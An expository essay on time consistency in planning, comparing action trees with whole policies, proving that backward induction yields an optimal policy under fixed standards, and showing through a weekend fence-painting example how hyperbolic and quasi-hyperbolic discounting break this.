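# Time consistency in planning: when an optimal action tree gives an optimal policy, and what goes wrong when it does not

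## Plans, action trees, policies and the meaning of time consistency

An agent is time-consistent, or dynamically consistent as economists also call it, if the plan it judges best at the start is still the one it judges best at every later moment the plan can lead to. Someone is not time-consistent if they resolve in January to start saving in March but in March would rather start in April, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

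An agent has two natural ways to plan ahead. It can choose one complete rule for how to act, or it can work out the best action at each point it might reach. If the agent is time-consistent, both methods lead to the same actions, and it never has reason to abandon its plan. Otherwise, the methods can lead to different actions from the first step.

### A weekend as a tree

On Friday evening, a householder with a shabby fence can buy paint or go to the cinema. The chance of a dry Saturday is 60%. If she bought paint, she chooses on Saturday morning between painting the fence and resting; otherwise she can only rest. The cinema gives her 1 point of enjoyment on Friday, and resting gives her 6 points on Saturday. Painting gives her nothing on Saturday, but on Sunday the fence gives her 10 points if she painted it in dry weather and 2 if she painted it in the rain.

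Buying, painting and resting are *actions*. The weather she wakes to is an *observation*. A *history* records all actions and observations up to some moment, such as "bought paint, woke to a dry morning". A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every history the agent might face. The householder has a real choice at three histories (Friday evening, a dry morning with paint, a wet morning with paint) and two actions at each, so she has eight policies. Four of them begin with the cinema and differ only in their instructions for mornings with paint in the house. Those mornings never occur under these four policies, so the eight policies produce only five different ways of behaving.

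A policy can make later actions depend on what happens, as in "buy on Friday, then paint on Saturday if it is dry and rest otherwise". A fixed sequence such as "buy on Friday, paint on Saturday" ignores the weather. When chance plays no part, a fixed sequence is enough, so *Scale-free adaptive planning for deterministic dynamics & discounted rewards* (2026) can treat planning as a search through sequences of actions. When there is something to observe, the plan has to branch. *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* draws such a plan as a "policy tree", which gives an action for the present and, at each later step, an action for each possible set of observations up to that point.

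An *action tree* is a tree of all possible histories in which each decision point is marked with the best action there, given the best choices after it. The householder fills it in from the end backwards. On a dry morning, painting brings 10 points and resting 6, so she marks "paint". On a wet morning, painting brings 2 and resting 6, so she marks "rest". A policy's *continuation value* at a given history is the value, judged at that history, of what the policy will bring from there on. With the choices she has marked, it is 10 on the dry morning and 6 on the wet one. Back on Friday, buying paint is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 and the cinema is worth 1 + 6 = 7, so she marks "buy". *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a paper on programs that play Atari games, calls this procedure "bottom-up dynamic programming" and notes that it works so simply on a tree of histories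 because a history only gets longer and so never repeats.

The figure 8.4 is also the *initial value* of the policy "buy, paint if dry, rest if wet", meaning the value of the whole policy judged before anything has happened.

So far a point on Sunday has counted as much as a point on Friday. Most models of choice over time let the agent *discount*, that is, give rewards different weights according to when they arrive. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, write the value of a policy π at a history as

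$$V^{\pi}_{d^k}(h_{<t}) = \sum_{i \ge t} R^{\pi}(h_{<t})_i \; d^k_i$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, $R^{\pi}(h_{<t})_i$ is the reward the agent can expect at step $i$ if it follows π from that history, and $d^k_i$ is the weight the agent gives to a reward at step $i$ when it judges policies at date $k$. The problem arises because the weights can depend on $k$: an agent may hold one set of weights on Friday and another on Saturday. Only the proportions between weights matter, since multiplying all of them by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies.

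Suppose the householder weights the days in one of two ways. Under *steady halving*, each day counts half as much as the day before it, so on Friday her weights for the three days are 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Under *today-first* weighting, the present day counts in full and every later day counts half, so on Friday her weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. The initial values of the five courses of conduct are then as follows.

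| Course of conduct | No discounting | Steady halving | Today-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy; paint if dry, rest if wet | **8.4** | 2.7 | **4.2** |
| Buy; paint in any weather | 6.8 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Buy; rest in any weather | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Buy; rest if dry, paint if wet | 4.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Cinema, then rest | 7.0 | **4.0** | 4.0 |

### Three ways to plan

To choose a whole policy, the householder reads down the column that fits her, takes the largest number and keeps to that row all weekend. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, called this the classical approach and thought it reasonable but seldom practical. Even with only two actions and two possible observations a day, a ten-day tree has 349,525 decision points, and so 2 to the power of 349,525 policies. Bellman's alternative was to ask only what a "practical man" needs to know, which is what to do at the present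 stage given the present state of affairs. An agent that fills in the ten-day tree from the last day backwards makes one comparison at each decision point, or 349,525 in total, which a computer can do easily.

One of Bellman's examples is similar to the fence. A miner has two gold mines and one delicate machine. Each day he sends the machine to one of the mines, where it either extracts a fixed fraction of the remaining gold or breaks for good, with known probabilities. The best policy is a short rule that sends the machine to the mine where the immediate expected gain is larger in proportion to the immediate expected loss. The miner doesn't need to list his visits in advance, because he can apply the rule each day to the amounts of gold left.

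A third procedure, probably the most common in practice, is to make a plan, carry out only its first action, observe what happens, and plan again from scratch. *A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning* (2024) describes this kind of planning, with a new search at each time step, and points out that the only mistakes that ultimately matter are those about the action at the root of the tree, which the agent is about to take. Lattimore and Hutter call the resulting behavior the "mixed policy", in which the agent acts at each step $t$ on whichever policy is best under the weights it holds at $t$.

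With no discounting, the householder goes to buy paint under all three procedures, and she paints if it is dry. Under steady halving, she goes to the cinema under all three. Under today-first weighting, the three procedures do not all lead to the same choices.

Judged on Friday, her best policy is to buy paint and use it if Saturday morning is dry, which has a value of 4.2. But on a dry Saturday she counts the 6 points of rest in full and the 10 points from the fence, still a day off, as 5, so she prefers to rest. If she fills in the action tree with the values she will hold at each decision point, she must therefore mark "rest" whether the morning is dry or wet. Buying paint is then worth only 3 to her on Friday, less than the 4 of the cinema, so she goes to the cinema. If she instead replans at every step, she buys the paint, because that is the first action of Friday's best policy, and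 then rests on Saturday even if it is dry. Judged on Friday, this is worth 3, when she could have had 4 by going to the cinema, which takes no willpower.

An agent that replans at every step can end up with no reward at all. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that at each step can either collect a reward and finish, or wait. The reward is 1/2 at the first step and 2/3 at the second, and it keeps growing but stays below 1. The agent cares only about the present step and the next. At the first step it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 next, and waits, intending to collect at the second step. But at the second step the next reward is again larger, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and receives nothing, because the period it cares about moves forward with it. An agent that counts every reward up to one fixed final date, and none after it, is time-consistent. Lattimore and Hutter add that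 many game-playing programs look a fixed number of moves ahead and seldom have this problem, presumably because few games have rewards that grow in this way.

### The exact definition

Lattimore and Hutter attach time consistency to the agent's weights. Write $\pi^*_{d^k}(h_{<t})$ for the action that the weights of date $k$ recommend at the history $h_{<t}$. The collection of weights for all dates is time-consistent if and only if, in every environment,

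$$\pi^*_{d^k}(h_{<t}) = \pi^*_{d^j}(h_{<t})$$

for every history $h_{<t}$ and all dates $k$ and $j$ no later than $t$. In words: take any situation the agent might get into, and any two dates up to and including that moment; the weights it holds on those dates must recommend the same action there. The today-first householder fails at the history "bought paint, dry morning". Her Friday weights favour painting, by 5 to 3. Her Saturday weights favour rest, by 6 to 5.

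The words "in every environment" matter because following a plan in one tree is weak evidence that an agent is time-consistent. If a freshly painted fence were worth 13 points instead of 10, it would count as 6.5 on Saturday morning and she would paint as planned, even though her weights would be as inconsistent as before.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, attach the property to a policy instead. They give the agent a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and call a policy π optimal and time-consistent if

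$$\pi(h_{<t}) = \arg\max_a V^{\pi}(h_{<t}\,a)$$

for all histories and all $t \le m$. The expression on the right is the value of taking action $a$ now and following π from then on. A policy passes if at no history could the agent do better by putting another action in place of the prescribed one and then going back to the policy.

Control theorists, who study how to steer systems over time, apply the same idea to a series of optimisation problems. The agent solves one at the start and can pose a new one at each later step. For Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, the series is time-consistent if the strategies that were optimal for the original problem remain optimal for all the later ones. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) cautions that whether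 a plan counts as consistent can depend on its form. If the plan consists of rules that respond to the current state, the agent can drop the rules for past steps and apply the rest unchanged to the later problem. A plan in another form may not carry over so directly.

These versions differ in edge cases. The definition at the start of this section covers only the histories the plan can lead to, because an optimal policy may contain bad instructions for histories it never reaches. For example, a policy that begins with the cinema may also include the instruction "if there is paint in the house and it is raining, paint". The instruction is absurd, but it does not make the policy any worse when judged on Friday, because the policy never leads to that morning. If the householder found herself there by accident, she would be right to ignore the instruction, and doing so would not make her inconsistent.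 Lattimore and Hutter avoid the problem by asking afresh, at every history, what each date's weights would recommend. Ties do not create inconsistency under the definition used here, because a plan is still best if another plan has become equally good.

### What time inconsistency is not

A householder who plans to paint on Saturday if it is dry and rest if it rains has not changed her plan when she spends a wet Saturday on the sofa. A plan in this sense specifies an action for each thing the agent might observe. Everitt and colleagues rightly call the agent inconsistent only if, after taking the first action and observing one of the things it allowed for, it does something other than what it had planned for that observation. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, made the same stipulation when he asked whether a person will keep to a plan even when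 his original expectations about his desires and means have come true.

If the householder gets news for which her plan had no branch, such as a neighbour turning up on Saturday with a spraying machine, her tree was incomplete and she has to draw a new one. She will also change course if she notices a mistake, such as adding wrongly on Friday or misremembering the forecast. In both cases her information or arithmetic has improved, but her standards of judgement have not changed.

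In practice, error and inconsistency can be hard to separate. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports experiments with a computer agent that knows how its environment works, and so has nothing to learn about it, but searches its tree only approximately. At each step, the experimenters recorded the agent's plan as a sequence of future actions. They then compared its next action with the one planned for that step and counted a mismatch as time inconsistency. They used only the plan from one step earlier, because the deeper parts of a plan lie near the point where the search stops and often misrepresent what the agent would do. As a result, the test can miss an agent that departs gradually from an older plan.

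Preferring earlier rewards, even strongly, does not by itself make the householder inconsistent. On Friday she is more impatient under steady halving than under today-first weighting, since Sunday counts for only a quarter. On a dry Saturday with paint in the house, she would rest under either weighting, by 6 to 5, but only today-first weighting makes her inconsistent. Under steady halving, rest on that morning already scores higher with Friday's weights, by 3 to 2.5, so she never planned to paint. Consistency depends on whether Saturday and Sunday keep the same importance relative to each other as Friday turns into Saturday. Under steady halving, Saturday counts twice as much as Sunday on both days, whereas under today-first weighting the two count equally on Friday and Saturday counts double once it arrives.

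### Where the question arose

Economists had long discussed why people favour the present. *The Development of a Theory of Rational Intertemporal Choice* (Loewe, 2006) traces this discussion from John Rae through William Stanley Jevons to Irving Fisher. In 1834, Rae explained saving by motives such as self-restraint and affection for one's heirs. None of the three produced a general formula for any number of rewards and dates.

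Paul Samuelson noted a special case of time consistency in 1937, in a paper on measuring utility, the economist's term for how much a person values an outcome. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that he brought in choices over time only because they would force a person to compare differences in utility. For simplicity, he assumed that the person discounts the future at a constant rate. Near the end, under the heading of "a less important point", he observed that such a person, discounting afresh from each new moment, will spend exactly as he would have if he had settled everything at the beginning. Samuelson had little faith in the model as psychology, and called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of this kind.

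Strotz took up the remark and asked what happens under other ways of discounting. He credited Samuelson, Friedrich Hayek and Maurice Allais with alluding to the problem, but believed that nobody had yet analysed it. His consumer has a fixed stock to use up over a fixed period and knows everything in advance. Strotz deliberately left out risk, and with it news, so any departure from the plan must come from the consumer's own valuations. If the consumer reconsiders from time to time, his actual spending consists of the opening parts of successive plans, none of which he completes.

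Strotz traced this to a distinction that was unnecessary in theories with a fixed present. A person may give weight to a glass of champagne next 26 September because that is his birthday, or because the date is a certain distance from today. That distance shrinks every day, so a weight that depends on it may change even though the birthday stays fixed. Strotz proved that, where weights depend on distance, only a constant rate of discount guarantees that the consumer will confirm his earlier plans.

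Bellman was studying planning as a computational problem in the same years, and his book *Dynamic Programming* followed in 1957. His principle of optimality holds that, whatever the first decision and the state it leads to, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal from that state on. This is compatible with the behavior of Strotz's consumer, because Bellman defined an optimal policy as the one most advantageous by a "preassigned criterion", and in his problems that criterion is the same at every stage. Strotz's consumer applies a new criterion each day because his weights shift with the date, so the rest of yesterday's optimal plan was optimal only under yesterday's weights.

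## Why an optimal action tree gives an optimal policy

With no discounting, the householder arrives at the same policy whether she compares all her courses of action or fills in her action tree from the last day backwards. Whatever the numbers, any agent that acts for a limited number of steps and judges by one standard throughout gets an optimal policy by marking the best action at each decision point. *Contributions to a computational theory of policy advice and avoidability* (2016) describes problems of this kind as well understood in principle and lists sources for the methods, starting with Bellman's 1957 book.

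### The proof

Suppose the agent acts for $m$ steps, with finitely many possible actions and observations at each. A history is *complete* if it covers all $m$ steps. The agent assigns a numerical utility $u(z)$ to each complete history $z$. The householder's utility is her total points for the weekend, but utility need not be a sum. Let $p(o \mid h,a)$ be the probability of observing $o$ after taking action $a$ at history $h$, and let $hao$ be the resulting history.

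At a complete history, the value of a policy π is simply the utility, $V^{\pi}(z) = u(z)$. At any earlier history it is the average of the values one step on:

$$V^{\pi}(h) = \sum_o p(o \mid h,a)\, V^{\pi}(hao), \qquad a = \pi(h)$$

At the empty history ∅, this gives the initial value. At later histories, it includes points the agent has already collected, which a continuation value leaves out. Those points are the same whatever the agent does next, so including them doesn't change its choices.

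In the action tree, the agent puts the best action in place of the policy's action:

$$V^{*}(z) = u(z), \qquad V^{*}(h) = \max_a \sum_o p(o \mid h,a)\, V^{*}(hao)$$

At each history, the optimal action tree marks an action that attains the maximum. Let π* be the policy that always takes the marked action. We claim that π* has value $V^{*}(h)$ at every history $h$, and that no policy has a higher value at any history.

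The proof works backwards. At a complete history every policy has the value $u(z)$, so the claim holds there. Now take an earlier history $h$ and suppose that the claim holds at all histories one step longer. For any policy π, with $a = \pi(h)$,

$$V^{\pi}(h) = \sum_o p(o \mid h,a)\, V^{\pi}(hao) \;\le\; \sum_o p(o \mid h,a)\, V^{*}(hao) \;\le\; V^{*}(h)$$

Switching to the best continuation in every branch cannot lower the agent's value, which gives the first inequality. Switching to the best action at $h$ cannot lower it either, which gives the second. π* already does both, so its value is $V^{*}(h)$. The claim therefore holds at $h$, then at histories one step shorter, and so on back to the beginning.

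The argument relies on being able to improve all the branches at once. A policy can take its instructions for dry mornings from one plan and its instructions for wet mornings from another, and the result is still a policy. After buying paint, the householder has four pairs of instructions, worth 0.6 × (10 or 6) + 0.4 × (2 or 6). She is free to choose each number in brackets without regard to the other, so she gets the largest total by taking the larger number in each bracket, which gives 8.4. In general, if $g$ is a rule that gives a continuation for each observation, and $f(o,c)$ is the value of continuation $c$ after observation $o$,

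$$\max_{g} \sum_o p(o)\, f(o, g(o)) = \sum_o p(o)\, \max_c f(o,c)$$

On the left the agent compares whole rules, and on the right it makes one comparison in each branch.

If she had to commit on Friday to a fixed sequence of actions, she would have to do the same thing on dry and wet mornings. The best sequence that starts with buying paint would then be worth only 6.8, so she would go to the cinema, which is worth 7.

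Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write the value of the action tree as a single formula in which maxima and averages alternate:

$$\max_{a_1} \sum_{o_1} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m}$$

They call this "expectimax" and describe it as an adaptation of the search used in games such as chess. A chess program assumes its opponent will make the most damaging reply, whereas an expectimax agent averages over the environment's possible responses.

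### From an optimal policy back to the tree

The result also holds in reverse, with one gap. If a policy π has the highest possible initial value, it is optimal at every history that it reaches with positive probability. Suppose it fell short at such a history $h$. The agent could follow the marked actions from $h$ on and keep to π everywhere else. Call this repaired policy π′. The repair would raise the initial value by

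$$V^{\pi'}(\varnothing) - V^{\pi}(\varnothing) = P(h \mid \pi)\,\bigl[V^{*}(h) - V^{\pi}(h)\bigr]$$

where $P(h \mid \pi)$ is the probability of reaching $h$ under π. Both factors are positive, so π was not optimal after all.

If π never reaches $h$, the first factor is zero, so an optimal policy can still prescribe absurd actions at such histories. An agent that fills in the whole tree avoids this because it looks for the best action at every history, including those it does not expect to reach.

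By the same formula, a policy that is almost optimal at the start can be far from optimal later. If its initial value is within 0.01 of the best, it may fall short by as much as 10 at a history with probability one in a thousand. An agent that saves effort by planning carelessly for unlikely events may therefore have good reason to replan when one of them happens. Replanning in this case does not make the agent time-inconsistent, because its original plan was already slightly suboptimal.

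### Ties

If two actions tie for best at some history $h$, then $V^{*}(h)$ is the same whichever one the agent marks, so every way of breaking ties gives an optimal policy. An agent that replans can break the same tie differently each time without losing value.

Leike and Hutter break ties by putting the actions in a fixed order and taking the first of the best ones. They note that detecting a tie can be harder than breaking it. An agent that calculates two values to more and more decimal places will eventually learn which is larger if they differ, but it will never learn this way that they are equal. They therefore also consider agents that accept any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. If an agent gives up at most ε at each of $m$ steps, it loses at most $mε$ in total.

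Ties do matter if the agent's standards change. Suppose the householder uses today-first weighting and a fence painted in dry weather is worth 12 points. On a dry Saturday, painting and resting both count as 6, so she is indifferent. On Friday, however, painting on a dry Saturday counts as 6 and resting counts as 3. Buying paint is therefore worth 4.8 to her on Friday if she will break Saturday's tie by painting, and 3 if she will break it by resting. The cinema is worth 4, so her best choice on Friday depends on how she will break the tie.

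Lattimore and Hutter show that this cannot happen with time-consistent weights. They compare the policy chosen at the start, the policy that results from replanning at every step, and any *subgame-perfect* policy, meaning one in which no later self would gain by changing its action, given what the other selves do. With such weights, all three have the same value, whichever date's weights are used to measure it and however the agent breaks ties.

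### The premises

The argument rests on five premises.

1. The agent uses the same utility over whole histories at every decision point.
2. Its later beliefs are its initial beliefs, updated by Bayes' rule.
3. The value of a plan rises if the continuation value of one branch rises and the others stay the same.
4. A choice at one decision point leaves the probabilities and payoffs on other branches as they were, and the agent can tell the decision points apart.
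5. Best choices exist: at every decision point, some way of carrying on is at least as good as all the others.

The proof uses the same $u$ and $p$ throughout. When the agent reaches a history $h$, it will agree with the mark it made there only if it still judges by that utility and by the probabilities its initial beliefs imply at $h$. The today-first householder has a new utility on Saturday, so the proof no longer gives her a reason to follow Friday's marks.

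An agent that maximises expected utility satisfies the premise about branches, because each branch that can occur has a positive weight in the average. The proof works for any other way of combining branches in which improving one branch always improves the whole, so some agents that do not maximise expected utility can also plan consistently.

Even if an improvement never does harm, a policy that is optimal at the start can be a bad one at a history it may well reach. Suppose that the cinema is closed and the householder judges a plan by its worst outcome. Buying paint and resting in any weather is worth 6. Buying paint and using it on a dry morning is also worth 6, because the wet morning is still the worst case. Both policies are optimal on Friday, but on a dry morning she prefers painting, by 10 to 6. Her action tree still gives her an optimal policy, but the converse fails because resting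 in any weather is optimal on Friday and not on a dry morning.

Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason for maximising expected value. They treat the choice of a policy as a single decision in which each policy is a bet on which complete history will occur. They then give four rules for betting. The agent must be willing to accept or reject any bet, and must accept a bet exactly when it would reject the reverse bet. It must also accept any combination of acceptable bets, and any bet that is certain to make a profit. An agent that follows these rules chooses as if it had one set of probabilities and maximised expected value. Sunehag and Hutter consider the rules appropriate for an agent that can optimise a plan for its entire life. If the other premises hold, such an agent can also reach its decision one branch at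 a time.

The premise that a choice on one branch doesn't affect the others is easy to overlook, because ordinary trees satisfy it. Suppose the householder has a neighbour who knows her well. He will help her on a dry morning, which makes painting the fence worth 20 points, but only if she would also paint in the rain. Painting in any weather is then worth 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 2 = 12.8. If she fills in the tree as before, she marks "rest" on the wet morning, because 6 is more than 2. She then gets no help on dry mornings, and her plan is worth only 8.4. She can't improve the two branches separately, because her instruction for wet mornings changes the payoff on dry ones. An agent that can't tell two decision points apart can't improve them separately either. For example, a driver who forgets which motorway exit he has reached must follow the same instruction at both.

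The essay *action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* similarly distinguishes simpler problems, where the environment responds only to what the agent does, from harder ones, where details of the agent's policy may leak out and affect the environment in some other way. The essay adds that sequential planning usually assumes the agent will fully control its later decisions, which is false if it may be sleep-deprived or poisoned by then. An agent that foresees such a lapse can sometimes handle it by treating the later action as a chance event in the tree and assigning it a probability, instead of treating it as a decision.

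### Planning with two hypotheses

The householder knew that the chance of a dry Saturday was 60%. An agent that doesn't know how its environment works can instead hold several hypotheses, each a complete description of how the environment responds to actions. It can still use an action tree if it averages the hypotheses, using fixed initial weights, into a single belief called a *Bayesian mixture* and updates that belief by Bayes' rule.

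An agent has two hypotheses and gives each a weight of 1/2. It can take a sure reward of 0.475 or go on. If it goes on, it sees signal A or signal B, each with probability 1/2 under both hypotheses, and then chooses between two actions, x and y. After either signal, x yields 0.5 under hypothesis 1 and nothing under hypothesis 2. After A, y yields nothing under hypothesis 1 and 0.9 under hypothesis 2. After B, y yields nothing under either hypothesis.

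To compare whole policies, it scores each of the four ways of going on under both hypotheses and averages the two scores.

| Policy | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on; x after A, x after B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Go on; x after A, y after B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Go on; y after A, x after B | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Go on; y after A, y after B | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Take the sure payment | 0.475 | 0.475 | **0.475** |

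The best way of going on is worth 0.35, so the agent takes the payment.

In the action tree, the agent starts with the choices after the signals. Each signal has probability 0.5 under both hypotheses, so neither changes the weights. After A, x is worth 0.25 and y is worth 0.45, so the agent marks y. After B, x is worth 0.25 and y is worth 0, so it marks x. Going on is worth 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.35, as in the table, so the agent marks the sure payment. An agent that plans on whichever hypothesis allows the highest value would go on instead, because choosing x after either signal is worth 0.5 under hypothesis 1.

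The two methods also agree for other weights. The agent should choose x after A if the weight of hypothesis 1 is above 9/14, or about 64%, and it should turn down the sure payment only if that weight is above 95%.

The two methods agree because the value of a fixed policy under the mixture is the weighted average of its values under the hypotheses. This remains true at later histories if the agent updates the weights:

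$$V^{\pi}_{\text{mix}}(h) = \sum_i w_i(h)\, V^{\pi}_i(h)$$

Here $V^{\pi}_i(h)$ is the value of π at $h$ under hypothesis $i$, and $w_i(h)$ is the updated weight of that hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to the initial weight times the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observations in $h$, given the agent's actions. Sunehag and Hutter use this property to show that a Bayesian agent with many hypotheses is equivalent to an agent with just one, the mixture. The proof requires a single $p$, so we can use the mixture as $p$ and leave the rest of the proof unchanged.

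The agent averages the values of a single policy across the hypotheses. It would be wrong to average the best value under each hypothesis instead. The best continuation after A is worth 0.5 under hypothesis 1 and 0.45 under hypothesis 2, which average to 0.475, the same as the sure payment. But to get that average, the agent would have to choose x after A when hypothesis 1 is true and y when hypothesis 2 is true. It can't do this, because its choices can depend only on what it has observed, and the true hypothesis is not part of that history.

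A small change to the tree shows why the agent has to update its weights. Let signal A have probability 0.8 under hypothesis 1 and 0.2 under hypothesis 2, and let the sure payment be 0.2. The best policy is now to go on and choose x after either signal, which is worth 0.25. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule raises the weight of hypothesis 1 to 0.8 when it sees A. It then values x at 0.4 and y at 0.18, so it chooses x as planned. An agent that keeps the weights at 1/2 values x at 0.25 and y at 0.45, so it switches to y. Evaluated at the start, going on and then switching is worth only 0.14, which is less than the sure payment. The agent's utility has not changed, and it abandons its plan only because its later beliefs do not follow from its earlier ones by Bayes' rule.

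### When there is no last step

If the agent may go on acting forever, the tree has no last step from which to work backwards, and there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example without discounting. At each step the agent can wait or stop. It receives $1 - 1/t$ if it first stops at step $t$, and nothing if it waits forever. Stopping at step 2 brings 0.5, and stopping at step 10 brings 0.9. The agent should stop at some point, but whichever step it picks, stopping one step later would be better.

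Suppose the agent tries to fill in an action tree anyway. There is no best continuation after waiting, so it values waiting at the smallest number that no continuation's reward can exceed, which is 1. Stopping always brings less than 1, so the agent marks "wait" at every step. Each mark is correct because waiting and stopping later could bring more than stopping now, but an agent that follows every mark never stops and so receives nothing.

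The agent that cared only about the present step and the next also waited forever, but its weights shifted with the date, whereas this agent's standards never change. For example, on every date before step 10, it ranks stopping at step 11 above stopping at step 10. It satisfies every premise except the one requiring that best choices exist.

With a deadline at step $m$, the agent would wait until then and receive $1 - 1/m$. Steady discounting also solves the problem. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, stopping at step 4 is worth about 0.547, compared with 0.540 at step 3 and 0.525 at step 5, and later steps are worth even less. With neither a deadline nor discounting, the agent can settle for a policy close enough to the upper limit, such as stopping at step 1,000 for 0.999, but it has to keep to that policy. If it reconsiders at step 1,000, it will find step 2,000 better,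 and if it keeps reconsidering, it may never stop.

An optimal policy exists even without a last step if there are finitely many actions and observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value still to come after step $t$ shrinks to zero as $t$ grows (Lattimore and Hutter, Theorem 8). The last condition holds in every environment if the discount weights have a finite sum. For example, if the weight halves each day, all the days after the tenth together carry less than a thousandth of the total weight.

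The proof combines two properties, *compactness* and *continuity*. Lattimore and Hutter count two policies as close if they prescribe the same actions for a long time. Compactness means that any endless list of policies contains some that get as close as one likes to a single policy. This holds because there are only finitely many ways to prescribe the first action, so infinitely many policies on the list agree about it. Among those, infinitely many also agree about the second step, and so on. The instructions on which they agree make up the single policy. Continuity means that close policies have nearly the same value, which is true if little value remains after the point where they diverge. If the initial values of the policies on a list approach the upper limit, then by compactness some of those policies get ever closer to a single policy. By continuity, that policy attains the limit,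 so it is optimal.

In the stopping example, the policies "stop at step 1", "stop at step 2" and so on converge to "never stop". Their values approach 1, but the value of never stopping is 0, so continuity fails.

The example also exposes a weakness in Lattimore and Hutter's statement of the theorem, which requires only that the remaining value shrink to zero for each policy separately. The stopping example meets this requirement, since a policy that stops at step 50 gains nothing afterwards and a policy that never stops gains nothing at all. Yet the example has no optimal policy. The proof needs the remaining value to shrink at a common rate for all policies. Weights with a finite sum guarantee this, so the theorem holds for the usual forms of discounting, but undiscounted problems need the stronger condition.

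Under that condition, the action tree also gives an optimal policy when there is no last step. By the same reasoning as in the finite case, an agent that follows the marks for $t$ steps has lost nothing so far. Its later actions can lose at most the value still to come, which approaches zero as $t$ grows. Wyeth and Hutter extend the existence result to agents whose utility is not a sum of rewards, provided that the utility is continuous, which roughly means that the first $n$ steps of a history determine its utility more and more closely as $n$ grows. They also state a form of the converse, that a policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal at all later times, except with probability 0.

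Writing values recursively makes some infinite trees easy to solve. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, and the agent chooses at each step between a safe action that brings 1 and a risky action that brings 2. Each risky action has a probability of 1/2 of ending everything before its reward arrives. After any step it survives, the agent faces the same tree with all the weights halved. The value $v$ of always playing safe therefore satisfies $v = 1/2 + v/2$, which gives 1. The value of always taking the risk satisfies $v = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + v/2)$, which gives 2/3.

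When the world can end, the agent's choice also depends on which histories it counts. Leike and Hutter examine an older definition of value for AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent. That definition counts only rewards in histories that continue forever. They imagine a choice between a reward of 1, after which the world ends, and a tiny reward, after which the world continues forever without any more rewards. An agent using the older definition takes the tiny reward because it values the other option at zero. An agent using the recursive definition counts each reward when it arrives, so it takes the reward of 1.

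## Discounting that changes as time passes

The proof that an optimal action tree gives an optimal policy assumes that the agent uses the same utility function at every decision point. Many agents that discount future rewards violate this assumption. If the weight of a reward depends on how far in the future it is, the weights change as time passes, and the agent can reverse a decision without having learned anything new.

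### Two payments, one day apart

Suppose a person gives a weight of 1/(1 + t) to money that arrives in t days. She can have 100 dollars in 30 days or 110 dollars in 31 days. The weights are 1/31 and 1/32, so the smaller payment is worth 3.23 to her now and the larger one 3.44, and she plans to wait for the larger one. On day 30 the smaller payment is available at once and the larger one is a day away, so the weights are 1 and 1/2. The payments are now worth 100 and 55 to her, and she takes the 100. Lattimore and Hutter use these two payments to illustrate a reversal that many people report.

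She changes her mind well before day 30. When the smaller payment is d days away, she compares 100/(1 + d) with 110/(2 + d), and these are equal when d is 9. So she is indifferent on day 21 and prefers the smaller payment from day 22 on.

Weights of the form 1/(1 + κt) are called *hyperbolic*, and a larger κ means more impatience. Under hyperbolic discounting, an extra day of waiting matters less the further off it is. With κ = 1, waiting from today until tomorrow halves a payment's value to her, but waiting from day 30 until day 31 reduces it by only about 3%. Under *geometric* discounting, also called exponential, each day's weight is a fixed fraction γ of the previous day's, so an extra day always takes away the same share of the value. If γ is 0.95, the larger payment is worth 104.5 for every 100 of the smaller one, whether the payments are a month away or due now, and she always waits.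 If γ is 0.9, it is worth 99, and she never plans to wait. The householder's steady halving is geometric discounting with γ = 1/2.

The householder's today-first weighting is an example of *quasi-hyperbolic* discounting, which Laibson named in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). The weights are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, ..., with β below 1, and the householder has β = 1/2 and δ = 1. Laibson took the formula from Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, who used it in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about its descendants. It keeps most of the simple arithmetic of geometric discounting but gives the present extra weight. Today, the day after tomorrow counts δ times as much as tomorrow, but once tomorrow arrives, the day after it counts only βδ times as much. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, the values in one of Laibson's graphs, the 110 dollars are worth 108.9 for every 100 of the smaller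 payment on each day before day 30, but only 65.3 on day 30 itself. A person with these weights therefore plans to wait for the 110 dollars but takes the smaller payment when day 30 arrives.

### Strotz's theorem

Strotz showed that weights based on distance are consistent only if the discount rate is constant. This is easy to derive when time passes in whole days. Let w(s) be the weight of a reward s days away. On day 0, the agent values day t + 1 relative to day t by the ratio w(t + 1)/w(t). On day t, it values the same two days by the ratio w(1)/w(0). If the two ratios differ for some t, the agent will change its mind about some pair of rewards. If they are equal for every t, each weight is the same multiple γ of the one before, so w(s) = γ^s w(0), which is geometric discounting.

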